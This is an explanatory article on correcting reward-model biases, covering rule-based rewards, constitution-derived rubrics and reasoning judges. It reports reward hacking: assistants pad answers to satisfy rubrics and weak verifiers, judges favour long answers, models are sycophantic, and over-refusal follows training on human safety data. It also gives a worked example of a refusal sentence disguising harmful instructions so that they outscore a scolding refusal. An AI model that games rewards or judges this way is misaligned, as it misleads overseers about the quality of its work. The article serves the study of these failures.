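| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
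| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same test answers, with the same original scores, corrected scores and true quality, so any benchmark result calculated from these must also be the same. Adding more features to the benchmark, or the true quality of every test answer, wouldn't help, because it would still lack information about what the starting model tends to write.

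The proof shows that a benchmark can fail in this way, not that it usually does. It also depends on the test answers not coming from the starting model. If developers test on the starting model's own answers and know β, they can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by exp(reward / β). Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. The reward model is also most likely to be badly wrong on those answers.

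Benchmarks that record only rankings also miss corrections that shrink all the scores without changing which answer wins. In the earlier poem example, the reward model scored the flattering answer 0.64 higher, and training with β at 0.1 made the assistant flatter 98.5% of the time. If a correction halved every score, the flattering answer would still win every comparison, so ranking accuracy would not change. But the margin would fall to 0.32, and the assistant would flatter 73% of the time. A correction could therefore appear to reduce a bias when it has only weakened the whole training signal, including the part that rewards good answers.

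### What thirty published methods report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, including several based on DPO. None reports enough evidence to show that its mitigation succeeded by the review's definition.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality falls in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improves, but the authors don't report what happened to a stated set of other shortcut features | 12 |
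| No measurement of quality | 13 |

The five works in the first row include the corrections by Fein and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. For these two, the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them, and a fall in one setting doesn't mean that either correction is generally harmful.

The twelve works in the second row are the best evidence that repairs can help. Some of the repairs may have moved a bias elsewhere, but the resulting answers were still better by each work's own measure, which may be all a developer needs. How much this counts against the argument's conclusion depends on that measure, because winning more comparisons on general prompts is little evidence of whether an assistant refuses dangerous requests or treats groups equally. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of a trained policy, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

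The evidence could also be missing because normal evaluation practice doesn't collect the data the new definition requires. Standard reward-model benchmarks don't involve a policy, and standard tests of assistants, such as AlpacaEval, report overall quality without tracking other shortcut features.

### The recommended test

Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can identify the outcome just by comparing the two policies' answers, if they can measure true quality and know which features are shortcuts. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. They recommend a practical test with several parts.

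1. Use the original and corrected reward models to train the same starting model, or to choose among its answers by best-of-N sampling.
2. Compare the quality of the resulting answers, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's instructions or criteria.
3. Measure changes in features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores.
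5. Repeat the comparison with a second starting model from a different family.
6. If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions of the correction.

The last step helps explain a failure. If removing half of the length effect improves the answers but removing all of it makes them worse, the correction was too strong. If the correction makes them worse at every strength, length probably carried useful information, and adjusting the strength won't fix the problem.

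The amount of computation needed depends mainly on whether developers train policies or use best-of-N sampling. With two reward models, two starting models and four runs of each combination, full training takes 16 runs. Testing three weaker corrections adds 24 more. This is feasible with a 3-billion-parameter assistant but not with a leading commercial one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using two starting models, but they trained all 12 assistants in their own experiment from the same one.

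Best-of-N sampling takes much less compute, because developers can generate one set of answers and use both reward models to select from it. But it can only select answers that the starting model already gives reasonably often, so it could miss a fault that appears after long training, when the policy has learned to write in new ways.

#### Which features to track

Passing the test shows only that none of the measured features changed. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would not have noticed Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for triple spaces or the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models. The automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy could suggest more features, but developers would still have to measure them in the trained policy's answers.

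Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. If ten features are independent and each has a 5% chance of appearing to change when it hasn't, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, or 40%

Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution. A developer could reduce the risk by repeating the test on new prompts and keeping only the changes that reappear.

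True quality is harder to measure. On factual questions, developers can check answers against a key, as in the TriviaQA test. For advice, tone or fairness, they have to rely on the judgment of people or another model, and both may share the reward model's biases. If the original training rewarded flattery because raters liked it, asking similar raters to judge the new policy would not reveal the problem.

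The test also compares averages, which can hide rare failures. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and a correction raises the rate of harmful answers to them from 5% to 10%, the rate across all prompts rises only from 0.05% to 0.10%. Developers can catch such failures by testing separately on dangerous prompts and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The reweighted model in *Patterning in Practice* made new errors on harmless requests, yet its overall RM-Bench score hardly changed.

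## Rules, rubrics and reasoning judges

Developers can rely less on a discriminative reward model rather than try to repair it. They can write down what a good answer must do and have a language model check each requirement, or they can have a judge model reason about an answer before scoring it. Both approaches use the reasons one answer is better than another, which a preference label leaves out.

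### How a rule-based reward works

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described an early version of this approach, developed at OpenAI. They had found that people's safety labels could train a model to behave in the wrong way. When raters ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. To correct this through comparisons, developers have to relabel old data or collect more, whereas with rules they can rewrite the rule.

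The method starts with a policy that sorts requests into types and says how the assistant should respond to each. Some call for a brief refusal, some for a sympathetic one, and others for a full answer. The researchers break each kind of response down into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology". A language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and gives the probability that each proposition is true. The reward is then

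total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability) over all propositions

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, and the rules score the answer on four propositions, with weights invented for this example: the answer apologises (+1), refuses (+2), judges the user (−2) or complies (−6). The reward model has learned only from comparisons of helpfulness.

| Answer | Apologises | Refuses | Judges the user | Complies | Rule score | Reward model's score | Total |
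|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.69 | −1.0 | 1.69 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.5 | −1.42 |
| Instructions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −5.86 | 3.0 | −2.86 |
| Refusal sentence, then instructions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −3.05 | 2.5 | −0.55 |

The polite refusal scores highest, although the reward model alone would have ranked the instructions first. But the disguised instructions outscore the scolding refusal, because their opening sentence earns 2.75 points. Raising the penalty for compliance from 6 to 8 would reverse that order. Another solution is to score combinations of propositions, as some of Mu and colleagues' features do. If an "ideal" refusal has to refuse, avoid judging the user and not comply, multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.91 for the polite refusal and 0.04 for the disguised instructions.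 A refusal sentence then earns little unless the rest of the answer also refuses.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings of synthetic answers. For each request that the assistant should refuse, a language model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content, so the researchers knew the right order and the reason for it. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The fitted rules for brief refusals used 20 features. Length was not among them, so the rule score could reward length only if length influenced the grader's verdicts.

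The result depends on the grader. Average accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. If its errors were independent, even the largest grader would judge all four propositions in the example correctly only about 77% of the time.

Mu and colleagues summarise their results with an F1 score, which combines safety with usefulness and is high only when both are high. Assistants trained with the rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for those trained on human safety data and 95.8 for those trained only to be helpful. The human data had made the assistant refuse too many harmless requests. Training with the rules avoided many of these refusals, with comparable safety. But F1 gives safety and usefulness equal weight, so it is of little use for judging an assistant for which one harmful answer is far worse than one needless refusal.

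These rules supplement the learned reward model, which still ranks answers that follow the rules equally well. Applying the rules also requires deciding which requests are unsafe, and Mu and colleagues used a separate moderation model to help with this. If that model misclassified a question about a video game as a real threat, the rules would reward the wrong response.

### A rubric built from a constitution

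Mu and colleagues wrote rules for four areas of unsafe content. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried to cover an assistant's behaviour in general. They started from the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. A Claude model turned the document into 329 rubric items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. The researchers used 89, mostly items whose scores varied enough in their experiments to be informative.

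A grader can't judge some items from a single answer. Praise for a poem, for example, may be sycophantic or deserved. To tell the difference, the grader gets a second answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, then checks whether the assessment of the poem changes.

The researchers obtained weights for the items by giving a language model the full constitution and several candidate answers. The model picked the best answer, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each of which also scored the items. They then fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings:

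probability of choosing an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over the answers left

With two answers left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the first premise still applies. Fitting gives weight to any item that separates preferred from rejected answers, but every item now has a name and a weight that developers can read.

#### The sycophancy weight

The weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's weights came from its own rankings, so the positive weight means that it tended to favour answers with higher sycophancy scores when the other items were equal. It did this even though the constitution discourages sycophancy, which shows that a judge told to follow a principle may not follow it in its choices.

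Gaebler and colleagues treat this as a bias in the labels. It could also be a shortcut, if Gemma preferred some quality that accompanied sycophancy and that no other item captured. Errors in Gemma's item scores could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the researchers could see the fault by reading the weights and correct it without collecting new preferences.

They tested several penalty sizes. For each, they selected the highest-scoring candidate answer to every prompt and fine-tuned the language model on those answers. They also penalised answers that moved away from the user's opinion just to seem independent. To measure the effect, they asked each trained model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it.

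Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect extended to written arguments. Some difference remained even with strong penalties, partly because of errors in the sycophancy scores.

When the researchers raised the weights on helpfulness, the trained models became more helpful but also gave more harmful answers. The rubric let the researchers choose a point on that trade-off but gave them no basis for deciding which point was right.

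#### Biased labels about jobs

In the fairness test, a model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one from an occupation in which at least 90% of workers are women and one in which at most 10% are. The researchers changed only the person's name and pronouns. They then biased the preference labels by reversing some of those that went against the stereotype. At the highest setting, every label favoured the stereotypical job.

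They trained five conventional reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, on these labels and fitted the rubric's weights to the same kind of labels. They then used each reward model to select answers for fine-tuning an assistant. With the conventional models, increasing the bias in the labels made the assistants' recommendations much more stereotypical, and the effect spread to film recommendations. With the rubric, the recommendations changed little.

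The rubric resisted the bias because none of its items directly measured whether an answer followed the gender stereotype. One item records whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so its weight can penalise unequal treatment but can't reward recommending nursing to women and construction to men. Other items could still introduce some of the bias if their scores happened to correlate with the stereotype.

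The comparison wasn't quite even, because the rubric's weights were fitted to 200 biased pairs plus unaltered rankings from the other three tasks, while the conventional models trained on 400 biased pairs alone. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep the rubric's weights from shifting. Training the conventional models on those rankings too would show how much of the difference came from the rubric itself.

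The results for the conventional models are also direct evidence for the sixth premise, because the experiment traces a known bias from the labels, through a reward model, to an assistant. However, the bias was a general pattern rather than a memorised exception. The restriction that protected the rubric also has a drawback, because a reward that cannot represent a stereotype about a group may also be unable to represent the group's real preferences. In the college example, a rubric with no item for financial need would not reward an assistant for recommending the Pell Grant to the students who need it.

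All the assistants in these experiments learned from fixed sets of candidate answers. Reinforcement learning would have let them generate new answers, including ones that satisfy the rubric without being good.

### How assistants exploit a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when assistants do have that opportunity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. A language model, called the verifier, checked whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They used no reward model trained on preferences.

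Answers to the medical questions still grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Lamparth and colleagues cite this as evidence that longer answers are also a problem with rewards that are not learned from preferences.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. For example, a rubric might list nine facts to mention and one requirement to say nothing false, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer that mentions four of the facts would score 5 out of 10, while a long answer that mentions eight but adds a false claim would score 8.

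To test whether the trained assistant had really improved, the researchers asked three leading language models to compare its answers with those of the original model. When given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of the medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

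| Quality | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges may have marked long answers harshly, because they were instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, the same trained assistant improved from 0.21 to 0.32, but most of HealthBench's weight also goes to things an answer should include. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and describe the link between the criteria and length as a correlation.

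The results above came from training with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Training with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, added a separate problem, because it often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required point. In the medical experiment, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the assistant's newly gained credits at the first check and 65% by the end. With the strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better verifier therefore reduced this kind of reward hacking, but could not supply criteria missing from the rubric.

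Shortening the answers may not be enough either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training against a rubric lowered ratings of how appropriate medical answers were, and that a version with answers 42% shorter did no better. It attributes this to adding up separate criteria. Its own method groups and rewrites the criteria before the judge applies them. With the same length limit for both methods, it won 83% of decided blind comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random each time the assistant is scored, so that it can't rely on one template.

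Such corrections need the same testing as corrections to a learned reward model. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on fixed answers cannot certify a correction, and their proof applies to any reward that produces a single score, including a rubric's.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A rubric lists what a judge should look for. A reasoning judge works through the answers before giving its verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges on the original RewardBench, with and without reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, at 4 billion parameters.

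| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Verdict only, with a written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning helped most on difficult comparisons, but a rubric worked better for safety. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge showed the same pattern, with safety accuracy of 71.6% when it gave only a verdict, 71.7% with reasoning and 84.5% with a rubric. This fits the view that safety judgements depend on a policy, which a judge can't work out by reasoning alone. But the researchers wrote separate rubrics for the different parts of RewardBench, so the rubrics may also have given the judge the benchmark's own criteria for a correct answer. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on safety in all three conditions.

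Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, its consistency was 91.3% with reasoning and 83.4% without. When they made the wrong answer longer, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. On the hard chat questions, the reasoning judge was only 71.9% consistent when the wrong answer was padded. An assistant trained against such a judge would have an incentive to pad its answers. Lamparth and colleagues collect further evidence that language-model judges favour long answers and that the judges' bias differs from that of human raters.

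It is less clear whether reasoning stops a judge from favouring its own style. Jayarao and colleagues labelled answers as the work of Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Reasoning raised average consistency from 91.2% to 93.2%, but lowered it from 85.7% to 83.7% on hard chat questions. This measures the effect of the label, and a judge could still favour unlabelled text that resembles its own. The risk is greatest when the same language model ranks the answers, scores the rubric and is then trained on the result, as in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments.

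#### Comparison with discriminative models

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared quick and reasoned judgements within one model. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give an immediate verdict, using a form of the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained it further to reason. The hybrid version reasons only when the immediate verdict is uncertain. JudgeBench, in the second-to-last column, tests difficult judgements that have objective answers.

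| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Hybrid | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B (discriminative) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Reasoning clearly improved Wu and colleagues' model. But the best discriminative model came within about a point of it on average and did better on two of the three benchmarks. Skywork's developers trained on about 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples, so reasoning may partly make up for having fewer labels.

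The advantage of reasoning on RM-Bench is the most relevant to shortcuts. Wu and colleagues found that generative judges did better than discriminative models on the benchmark's Hard comparisons and worse on its Easy ones. They interpret this as the two types having complementary strengths. However, the right answer in the Easy comparisons is written in a more elaborate style than the wrong one, so a model that relied on style would also do well there. Some of the discriminative models' advantage on these comparisons could therefore come from that shortcut.

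Wang and colleagues found that reasoning judges can reach the right verdict through a flawed critique. Wu and colleagues rewarded their model only for using the right format and reaching the right verdict, so the reward did not depend on whether its reasoning was sound.

### What laboratories disclose

How much these alternatives weaken the argument depends on what developers use. In 2024, Mu and colleagues described a production system in which OpenAI would regularly retrain an assistant against a learned reward model, with the rules as an addition. In its later accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the goblins, OpenAI does not make clear how much of the reward came from models trained on human comparisons.

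The question can't be answered from Anthropic's published constitution alone. Gaebler and colleagues, who work at universities, showed that a rubric reward can be built from it, but not that Anthropic trains Claude this way. The older Constitutional AI method also kept a learned reward model. Mu and colleagues explain that an AI system supplied some of the comparisons, and developers then trained a reward model on them. This training still uses the Bradley-Terry loss, whoever provides the labels.

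*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF, but some parts of training no longer need a learned model to judge quality. In maths and coding, developers can check an answer against a key or run a program's tests. Advice, tone and fairness can't be checked in these ways, and a preference model's faults would matter most in these areas.

Reward models' errors about refusals will matter less than the fifth premise suggests if developers now use these models mainly to judge style and let separate rules decide when to refuse. But if a learned score still settles difficult cases, or can outweigh the rules as it did for the disguised bomb instructions, the premise still mostly holds. To show which is true of a particular assistant, its developer would have to publish which reward signals came from human comparisons, which prompts they applied to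 and how much weight each had.
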